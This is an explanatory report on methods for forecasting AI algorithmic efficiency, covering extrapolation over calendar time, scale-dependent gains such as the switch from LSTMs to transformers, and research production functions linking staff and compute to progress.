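Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) projects algorithmic progress over calendar time to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Each run of the simulation draws a yearly rate of progress from estimates for image recognition, centred on 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year. It multiplies this rate by a second random number, because progress towards transformative AI may be faster or slower than progress on images. It also draws a limit on the total gain, and growth slows as efficiency approaches that limit. In each run, transformative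 AI arrives in the first year when effective compute exceeds a randomly drawn requirement.

The median date was 2029, with an 80% range of 2025 to 2084. In runs with low limits on spending or algorithms, growth can fade before effective compute reaches the requirement, which helps explain the very late dates. Epoch AI cautioned that models of this kind can overstate the chance of long timelines, and that the results did not represent its overall view.

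Each run keeps the same underlying rate throughout, which makes the range of outcomes much wider. If a forecaster is 80% confident that the halving time is between 5 and 14 months, using one rate per run gives a five-year gain of about 20-fold to 4,100-fold. If the program drew a new rate every year, fast and slow years would partly cancel, and the range would shrink to roughly 85-fold to 930-fold. That range is too narrow, because forecasters are mostly unsure about the long-run rate rather than year-to-year variation.

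### Forecasts that start from a yearly rate

An early example is *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a 2020 blog post. It extrapolated the 16-month halving time for image classifiers to a gain of about 160-fold by 2030, and widened that to between 100-fold and 1,000-fold for AI in general. The author later added a note saying they had become less confident about algorithmic progress.

AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, uses a constant rate of progress as a baseline and then speeds it up. Its *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an AI would match the best engineer at a leading AI company on any coding task, while working much faster and at lower cost. One of its two methods starts from an AI that has mastered a set of research-engineering tasks. It lists the abilities this AI would still lack, such as handling very large codebases, and estimates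 how many months each would take at the 2024 rate of AI progress. Lifland's central estimates for the seven gaps add up to about three and a half years. The simulation then shortens this time to account for AI help with the research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used a similar structure in *Takeoff Forecast*, the companion forecast for what happens next. They estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone without AI help or extra training compute, then divided that time by a multiplier for AI assistance.

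The 2024 rate includes both compute and algorithms, and both forecasts attribute about half of recent progress to each. If physical compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms supplied half of all doublings in effective compute, efficiency also grew fivefold a year. The one-half share is a rough judgement, and *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* lists lower estimates of the software share, including one of 35% and one of 5% to 40%. If the share were 35%, efficiency would have grown only about 2.4-fold a year.

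*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, also starts from a past rate of efficiency growth, but the rate then changes. Efficiency grows at 70% a year at the start of 2025, which would double it in about a year. After that, its growth depends on research spending, becomes harder to sustain as efficiency rises, and slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling. Epoch AI presents the results as conditional on these assumptions, not as its own predictions.

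Any long projection depends on the maximum possible gain in algorithmic efficiency. *GATE* allows for a maximum of between 50-fold and 100-million-fold over 2025 algorithms. At a halving time of eight months, efficiency would reach the lowest limit in under four years and the highest in about eighteen.

### The case for a constant rate

The method's main practical advantage is that it needs no forecast of compute, which is hard to get right. By Epoch AI's figures, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A forecaster who had tied efficiency to chip sales in 2023 would have needed to foresee that slowdown. There is also some evidence that progress can continue without much more compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho observes that models had improved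 over the previous year with little growth in training compute, and he attributes the improvement mainly to better data.

The trend has also held through large changes in how researchers build models. The language models in the 2012 to 2023 data include both transformers and the recurrent networks that came before them. *GATE* cites estimates of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for both language models and image recognition, two fields that used different designs for most of that period. This support is weaker than it seems, because an equation that assumes a constant rate, like the one Ho and colleagues fitted, gives a single average even if progress came in steps.

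In theory, many small discoveries average out. If progress consists of 100 independent improvements of similar size, the total varies, in percentage terms, only a tenth as much as a single improvement does. The overall rate could therefore be steady even though nobody can predict which ideas will work, much as an insurer can predict its total claims without knowing who will make them.

### Growing budgets and rare jumps

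A steady trend may depend on inputs that have been growing steadily. In *GATE*, if spending on software research stayed at its initial $5 billion a year, efficiency would rise about tenfold in five years, even with no ceiling on efficiency. Constant efficiency growth of 70% a year would raise it 33-fold over the same period. With the model's default settings, sustaining that growth would require spending to rise about fivefold a year, reaching roughly $15 trillion after five years.

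Those settings are speculative. The effect of research effort comes from a study of Stockfish, a chess program, and the model's developers reduced it by about two-thirds, assuming that extra money buys proportionally less effort. Without that reduction, spending would need to grow only about 75% a year to keep the rate constant, which is still rapid growth.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI 2027's developers explain that their earlier timelines model implicitly assumed that further efficiency gains would be no harder to find than past ones. Under that assumption, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. They corrected this and also projected slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff, since chip production, investment, recruitment and energy could all become limits. That slower growth alone delayed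 their forecast by about a year.

The averaging argument also fails if a few discoveries account for most of the gain. The transformer, introduced in 2017, appears to be one of them. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, may be another, since Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes them as being as large an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks.

Suppose such jumps come at random about once every seven years and each multiplies efficiency by ten. Over five years there is a 49% chance of no jump, a 35% chance of one and a 16% chance of two or more. The total gain could vary a hundredfold even if the forecaster knew the long-run average exactly. A smooth curve does not show this uncertainty, which is largest over short periods, where people usually trust a trend most.

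### Whether the slope has changed

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of slope using four measures of what models can do:

- its general capabilities index
- the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

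The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line that could bend once, and five curves that could accelerate. They fitted each curve to the earlier models, used it to predict the later ones, then added one more model and repeated this. They ranked the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months, then left out observations to see whether the ranking changed.

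Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also fit well, so the test shows that progress sped up but not how fast it will be in future. The split also relies on hindsight, because nobody fitting a trend in early 2024 could have known that reasoning models would need their own line.

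WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fit its results best. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much, which matters for a milestone as broad as HLMI.

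The size of the change in efficiency is harder to work out, because these measures also reflect growth in compute. In Epoch AI's latest figures, the capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for other models. If compute contributed 3 of the 6 points and still contributes 3, the contribution from everything else has risen from 3 points a year to 11, nearly four times as much. But reasoning models also use more compute for reinforcement learning and for each answer, so some of those 11 points come from extra compute.

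The faster trend may not last either. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued in December 2025 that companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. Once reinforcement learning made up most of their training compute, they would no longer be able to increase it as quickly, and progress would fall back towards its long-run average. He expected this slowdown to start around then, but the index did not slow over the following nine months. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year.

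### Checks before projecting

Refitting the trend to the last two years alone is a useful check. Lifland and Jurkovic weighed METR's doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 against 3.5 months from 2024 onwards. Over five years, the slower rate lengthens the time horizon about 380-fold and the faster one about 145,000-fold. They settled on 4.5 months because the longer trend rested on more data and the shorter one was more recent.

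A single new model should not change the estimate much. Anthropic's Mythos appeared to make six months of progress in two months on the company's own index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not keep repeating. Outside estimates placed Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index.

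Another check is to remove the largest single innovation. Seven years at an eight-month halving time is 10.5 doublings of efficiency. If one discovery supplied a tenfold gain, or 3.3 doublings, the remaining 7.2 imply a halving time of nearly 12 months. The five-year projection then falls from 181-fold to about 35-fold. The lower figure is a reasonable low case for a period without another major discovery, but too low as a central estimate, because large discoveries have happened more than once.

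The forecaster should also compare how well a straight line and a broken line predict data left out of the fit. The broken line can change slope, so it always fits past data at least as well. Frequent model releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch AI guarded against this by repeating its test with daily values interpolated between record-setting models.

A forecaster who chooses the broken line still has to decide how long to rely on the new slope. The AI Futures Project suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will last about as long as it already has. By that rule, the trend since 2012 supports a projection of more than a decade, and the faster one since late 2024 supports only about two years. A forecaster who thought the halving time had shortened from eight months to five could use five months for the first two years and eight for the next three. That gives a 630-fold gain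 after five years, compared with 181-fold on the old trend and 4,096-fold if the faster one lasted all five years.

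## Projecting with compute: gains that grow with the size of the training run

Part of the past gain in algorithmic efficiency seems to have come from using a few existing ideas in larger and larger training runs. Forecasters have to project the gain from these scale-dependent innovations as a function of training compute, because a projection over calendar time doesn't account for how fast training runs grow.

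### How one innovation can give a growing gain

For a given training method, loss falls with compute roughly as

L − L₀ = a·C^(−α)

Here a sets the height of the curve above the lower limit L₀, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast the remaining loss falls. If two methods have the same exponent, the better one reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If the new method has a larger exponent, its advantage grows with the size of the training run.

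Suppose the old method needs compute C₁ to reach some loss and the new one needs C₂. Then

a₁·C₁^(−α₁) = a₂·C₂^(−α₂)

C₁/C₂ = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₁)·C₂^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

The ratio C₁/C₂ is the compute-equivalent gain, and it rises as a power of the compute in the new run. This is the compute-based formula with η equal to α₂/α₁ − 1. The gain keeps growing as training runs get larger, even without further discoveries.

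Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to transformers and to long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which were widely used for language before the transformer. The exponents were 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, which makes η about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. An eightfold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP would grow to about 700-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. Halving the remaining loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM.

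### Testing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues first posted their study in November 2025, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They asked which innovations made up the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced individual components with older versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

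Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each main calculation instead of after it. A better method of adjusting the parameters during training gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of marking each token's position gave one of 1.44-fold. Changing how the size of the adjustments varies over a run made a difference of less than 5%.

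Multiplying these individual gains together overstates their joint effect. When the team reverted four components at once to match an early transformer, multiplying the individual gains implied a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T, because the other parts were not designed for it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

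The team also included estimates from other studies for what it could not test: twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, threefold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total was about 76-fold, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

### From LSTMs to transformers

To see whether scale explained the rest, the team trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The modern transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the tested range. By the formula above, an increase that large requires about 30 times as much compute.

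The early transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. The components added since 2017 therefore shifted the curve without changing its slope much, and almost all of the change in slope came from the switch to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from the later components as constant, which is reasonable within the tested range. But if the small difference in exponents is real, that gain would roughly double between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.

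### Balancing model size against data

The second scale-dependent change was a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute (C) into a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and text only as C^0.27. Researchers at DeepMind then showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the two should grow at roughly the same rate. Developers who followed the old rule built models that were too large for their data, and the imbalance got worse as compute grew.

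Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from DeepMind's published loss equation instead of training new models. Their formula gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18-fold at 10²⁴. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted two years partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it took a series of expensive runs.

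### Rebuilding the total

The team then extrapolated its curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for the largest training budgets of 2023. Because the gains multiply, each one's share of the total is measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 balance of size and data | 352-fold | 72% |
| 2020 balance to 2022 balance | 3.7-fold | 16% |
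| Changes with a constant gain, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 averages about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in Ho and colleagues' study. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or errors in the exponents.

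These figures come from the current version of the paper. The abstract in the conference listing for Gundlach and colleagues still gives an earlier total of 6,930-fold, with a similar share for scale-dependent changes. Byrnes had suspected that the earlier version attributed too much of the 22,000-fold gain to the innovations it covered, because it left out others, such as those that let models handle long documents. The current total is lower, so more of the gain could come from the omitted innovations.

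### How far to trust the extrapolation

The evidence that the slopes differ is stronger than the evidence for any particular total gain. All the models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the LSTM curve has to be extended by about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 compute budgets.

The effect of small errors in the exponents grows over that distance. When the team varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes still made up most of it.

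The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001, much smaller than 25%, so the main risk is a flaw in the experiment. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while few have tried to scale LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might improve faster with compute, and the transformer's advantage would then grow more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work with mixed results. A 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper curve for transformers, but a 2022 study of translation found little difference between transformers and designs that were partly LSTM.

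The reconstruction also stops in 2023, leaves out reinforcement learning and includes no gain from data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is probably also scale-dependent. This training rewards correct answers, so it can't work until a model is good enough to find some. Small models also seem to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. No one has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, so its scale dependence is only a reasonable guess.

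### Gains that other studies measured at several scales

The gain from mixture-of-experts designs may grow with compute rather than stay constant. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the advantage of these designs over "dense" transformers, which use the whole network for every token, grows as a power of compute. They predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time.

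To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute. Forethought cites another study that estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP, so the size of the gain is unsettled, but both studies found that it grows with compute. Replacing the twofold gain in the 2023 reconstruction with a sevenfold one would overstate it, since better ways of scaling the number of experts are fairly recent.

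Other gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compares ten optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The fastest were 1.4 times as efficient as the standard one, AdamW, in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion. Applying the 1.4-fold figure to a frontier model would probably overstate the gain.

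Data filtering can even become harmful when larger models are trained for long enough. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from the web archive Common Crawl. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, most of the filters looked likely to keep outperforming the unfiltered text however long training lasted. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than every filtered version.

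A large model can evidently learn even from very poor text. Adding documents with their words shuffled made the 15-million-parameter model worse, but most such additions improved the 330-million-parameter model once it had trained long enough. Mohri and colleagues suggest that shuffled text still shows which words tend to occur together.

They estimate that a developer with 240 trillion tokens of web text might do best without filtering at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is far beyond today's largest runs, so filtering should remain useful for now. The result still weakens the case for extrapolating past gains from data. Patel and Han measured their 12-fold saving from better text at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and much of the improvement in that text came from filtering.

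### Sorting innovations by their dependence on compute

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which give similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent ones, which give large gains at high compute but little or no benefit, or even harm, at low compute.

From published results, they classed the transformer (a 20- to 50-fold gain) and mixture-of-experts designs (7- to 11-fold) as compute-dependent. They also put two changes to attention, the calculation that relates each token to the others, in this class: sparse attention, which skips some of the comparisons, and multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some intermediate results. They classed layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention as compute-independent.

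They then used nanoGPT, a small open copy of GPT-2, to test the innovations that needed less compute. They trained it at two sizes, for 50,000 steps per run. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Innovation | Class | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
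| FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary encoding together | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues take the results as support for their classes, but the results fit those classes only loosely. The two compute-dependent changes did harm in the smaller model and gave no gain in the larger one. The joint gain from the three compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it was not independent of compute over this range. One figure for sparse attention in the larger model also looks wrong, because its loss was lower than the baseline's, 3.42 against 3.54, which by the study's own definition should give a gain above 1.

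The classification is more useful as a question to ask about each innovation than as a measurement. In the post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, team member Josephson (2025) estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That figure relies mainly on the team's reading of earlier papers, because the experiments included neither of the two largest innovations, the transformer and mixture-of-experts. Josephson also describes the classes as two ends of a range, because innovations depend on compute to different degrees.

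### Progress depends on the baseline

If gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old algorithm serves as the baseline. In an example from Byrnes, developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold by 2025, a researcher who measures progress against LSTMs will find efficiency rising by almost 40% a year, even though no one has improved an algorithm since 2018.

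Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. The efficiency of the series rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. The same models are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, so the growth rate measured against that baseline is zero.

The figure of zero assumes that the mixture-of-experts gain is constant. If Tian and colleagues are right that the gain grows with compute, efficiency relative to dense transformers would also rise, though probably more slowly than efficiency relative to LSTMs.

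A forecast of HLMI should measure efficiency gains against the method that its compute requirement assumes. Suppose a forecaster estimates that HLMI would take 10³⁰ FLOP with today's transformers. The growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs does not lower that figure, because the estimate already assumes a transformer. Reducing the estimate at a rate measured against LSTMs would count the benefit of scaling transformers twice.

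Adopting a better architecture does count as progress, because it lowers the compute requirement at the time of adoption. Forethought quotes an extrapolation from the first version of the Gundlach study that puts the transformer's advantage at about 91-fold in training runs of the size common in 2017, when it appeared. Another innovation that large would bring HLMI much closer. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how often such innovations arrive, which they can't do from a smooth rate measured against LSTMs.

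### Ho's response

In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho largely accepted the argument and acknowledged that statistical estimates like his own from 2024 tend to assume that efficiency gains don't depend on scale. Data on old and new models of every size could separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger runs, but the largest models are usually also the most recent.

Ho also found the high estimates hard to explain by new algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is his own best guess, the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, although the two designs are not very different. Better data and gains that grow with the size of the training run could each account for part of such a gap.

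He did not want to rely heavily on one study, and he called its five-order-of-magnitude extrapolation "heroic". The strength of scale dependence might change with scale, in which case curves from tiny models would be a poor guide to large ones. He also doubted that scale dependence could explain the most recent gains, which he attributed mainly to better data. He noted, however, that better data could also make the curve steeper.

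The capability-index study by Ho and colleagues has a similar gap. They assumed that better algorithms add the same amount of capability at every compute budget. If better algorithms also make extra compute more useful, the compute they save varies with the level of capability, and no single yearly rate is correct. Ho and colleagues left testing this assumption for future work, which would require direct evidence of how much models improved at several fixed budgets. Their sixfold yearly rate may therefore include gains that depended on growing compute.

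### What smaller developers gain

Developers with less compute benefit less from a scale-dependent innovation. If η is 0.39, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute gets about a sixth of the leader's gain from switching to transformers. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware. Over a similar period, algorithms improved efficiency by a factor of thousands for developers at the frontier.

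Few serious developers are as small as that. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed no better. The comparison is rough because the data and chips differed. Josephson notes that the most important techniques in DeepSeek-V3 were compute-dependent. DeepSeek was evidently large enough to benefit from them, even with about a tenth of Meta's chip-hours. Smaller developers can also distil larger models.

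They may be at a greater disadvantage in discovering new methods. Suppose a new design has an exponent of 0.100 instead of 0.093 and is as efficient as today's transformers at 10²² FLOP. At 10²⁷ FLOP it would be about 2.4 times as efficient, but in a test at 10²⁰ FLOP it would need about 40% more compute to match them. A researcher who could run only the small test would probably reject it.

Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also observes that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though few developers can now afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outside researchers have. In the example above, a researcher could notice the steeper slope by testing at several sizes, but a difference that small would be easy to miss.

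### If growth in compute slows

With η at 0.39, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows about 1.9-fold a year if compute grows fivefold each year, 1.3-fold if compute doubles, and not at all if compute stays the same. Similarly, any future innovation that changes the slope would deliver its gain at the current scale immediately, and the rest only as training runs grew.

Forethought uses the first version of the Gundlach results to estimate how much growth in compute contributed to past efficiency gains. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so without another change on that scale, progress at constant compute would be even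 slower, by a large margin.

This affects how well a legal limit on training runs would work. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, in which case the cap would soon stop working unless governments also restricted research on algorithms. Forethought argues that if much of the fall came from larger runs, a cap would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

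A policy that tried to hold back algorithms while letting compute grow would become harder to maintain, because larger runs make scale-dependent innovations easier to notice. Forethought suggests that if no one had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold, so someone would soon find it.

Past progress at constant compute is an uncertain guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower. Forethought's lower historical estimate is a reason to expect slow progress if compute stops growing. But larger compute budgets may also make useful some algorithms that didn't help at smaller scales, and no one knows how many there are or how much they would help. If compute stopped growing at 10³² FLOP, researchers might still have many such algorithms to find, even though only one large gain is on record at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

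## Projecting from research inputs: staff and experiments

Better algorithms come from researchers, who usually need computers to test their ideas. A forecaster can therefore project efficiency by estimating how much research developers will do and how much efficiency it will yield. This method needs more data than extrapolating over time or with compute, but it offers an explanation for the trends those methods rely on.

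### The research production function

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model in 1995 to relate research to growth in a whole economy. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In its common form, the growth rate of efficiency is

(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

- A is algorithmic efficiency.
- I is research input, a single number that combines research labour (L) with research compute (E).
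- θ is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ, between 0 and 1, shows how much extra input speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, the growth rate rises by only 41%, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.
- β shows how much harder improvements become to find. If β is 0.5, the same input gives 29% slower growth once efficiency has doubled.

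β is positive because developers can make each discovery only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that is now used up. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for compute slowdowns is the special case in which I is research compute alone.

### Steady growth and one-off increases

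Let g_A be the growth rate of efficiency and g_I the growth rate of research input. Taking logarithms of the equation and differentiating shows that g_A itself changes at the proportional rate

λ·g_I − β·g_A

If efficiency is growing faster than (λ/β)·g_I, this expression is negative and growth slows down. If efficiency is growing more slowly than that, growth speeds up. With steady growth in inputs, efficiency therefore settles at

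g_A = r·g_I, where r = λ/β

The ratio r is the returns to research. If r is 1 and developers triple their research input every year, efficiency also triples every year. On this account, efficiency has grown at a steady rate because research input has, and its growth will speed up or slow down when the growth of research input does.

A one-off increase has a different effect. Multiplying the original equation by A^β and adding up over time gives a form that Tadepalli also uses:

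A^β = A₀^β + βθ·∫I^λ dt

If a laboratory permanently doubles its input relative to its earlier plan, every later contribution to the integral is 2^λ times as large. Once research done before the change is a negligible part of the total, A^β is 2^λ times as high as it would have been, and A is 2^(λ/β), or 2^r, times as high. The growth rate jumps and then gradually returns to its old value.

Suppose r is 1 and both inputs and efficiency have been doubling every year. If a laboratory doubles its inputs, it moves one year ahead of its hiring and spending plan, and its algorithms eventually get one year ahead too. If it went back to the old plan, the lead would fade.

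How fast this happens depends on λ and β separately. Every row of the table has r = 1 and the same history up to the change.

| λ and β | Immediate rise in growth rate when input doubles | Efficiency relative to the old path after 1 year | After 5 years | In the long run | Total gain over 5 years if input stops growing instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19-fold | 1.13 | 1.52 | 2 | 12-fold |
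| 0.5 | 1.41-fold | 1.26 | 1.80 | 2 | 7.5-fold |
| 1 | 2-fold | 1.50 | 1.97 | 2 | 4.5-fold |

The last column is the most useful for a forecaster who expects a slowdown. Over the same five years, time-based extrapolation would give a 32-fold gain and compute-based extrapolation would give none. The research equation gives a gain between the two, because a constant number of researchers with a constant supply of chips still makes discoveries, but at a falling rate. The compute-based formula therefore underestimates progress if growth stops.

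Unfortunately, a long period of steady growth reveals r but says little about λ or β, so the forecaster has to try several values.

### Weaknesses of the equation

There is little evidence that research input drives progress in the way the equation assumes. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho reviewed methods for estimating the equation's parameters. They found remarkably weak statistical evidence that the number of researchers explained economy-wide productivity gains at all. The link was clearer in computer chess, where their data were best, but even there, simply dividing output growth by input growth probably overstated the returns considerably.

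Other equations would also fit a smooth history. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the standard equation to technology in general, and also considers one in which ideas never become harder to find and the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. Under that equation, each doubling of staff would permanently raise the growth rate, so steady growth in staff would make progress accelerate.

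The inputs are also hard to measure. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that AI companies borrow ideas from outside. For example, language models use a type of connection between layers that draws heavily on computer vision research, which a count of language researchers would leave out. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the companies' have, so including them would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r.

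Jones designed the model for economies whose inputs and output grow by a few percent a year, whereas AI laboratories have been more than doubling their inputs annually. Ho and Whitfill also note that the model does not limit how much research can happen at once, so it would allow unlimited progress in five minutes given enough researchers. In practice, experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Phil Trammell, an economist, has proposed a version in which a sudden, large increase in research has little effect until efficiency has caught up, but this version is harder to estimate.

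Treating labour as a single quantity causes another problem. Tadepalli observes that in this model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The problem is minor while laboratories keep hiring similar people. It becomes serious if the type of staff changes, for example when a company adds many AI systems that are good at some research tasks and poor at others.

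### How much compute discoveries have needed

Compute is a large input to AI research. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of computing operations than of spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

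Experiments take so much compute partly because small tests can be misleading. Josephson argues that the benefits of the largest advances appear only at scale. If so, a laboratory with many researchers and few chips would miss them.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected direct evidence on this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the compute for every model trained for it and work out the speed of the hardware. For comparison, an H100 chip runs at about 1,000 trillion operations a second.

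| Innovation | What it does | Total operations in the original experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Network design behind current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Rescales numbers inside the network | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's memory over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
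| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up one of the main calculations | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

ZeRO shows why Barnett measured hardware separately from total compute. Its inventors needed many chips at once to show that it worked, but they did not have to train a whole model. A quarter of the innovations, including ZeRO, used negligible total compute.

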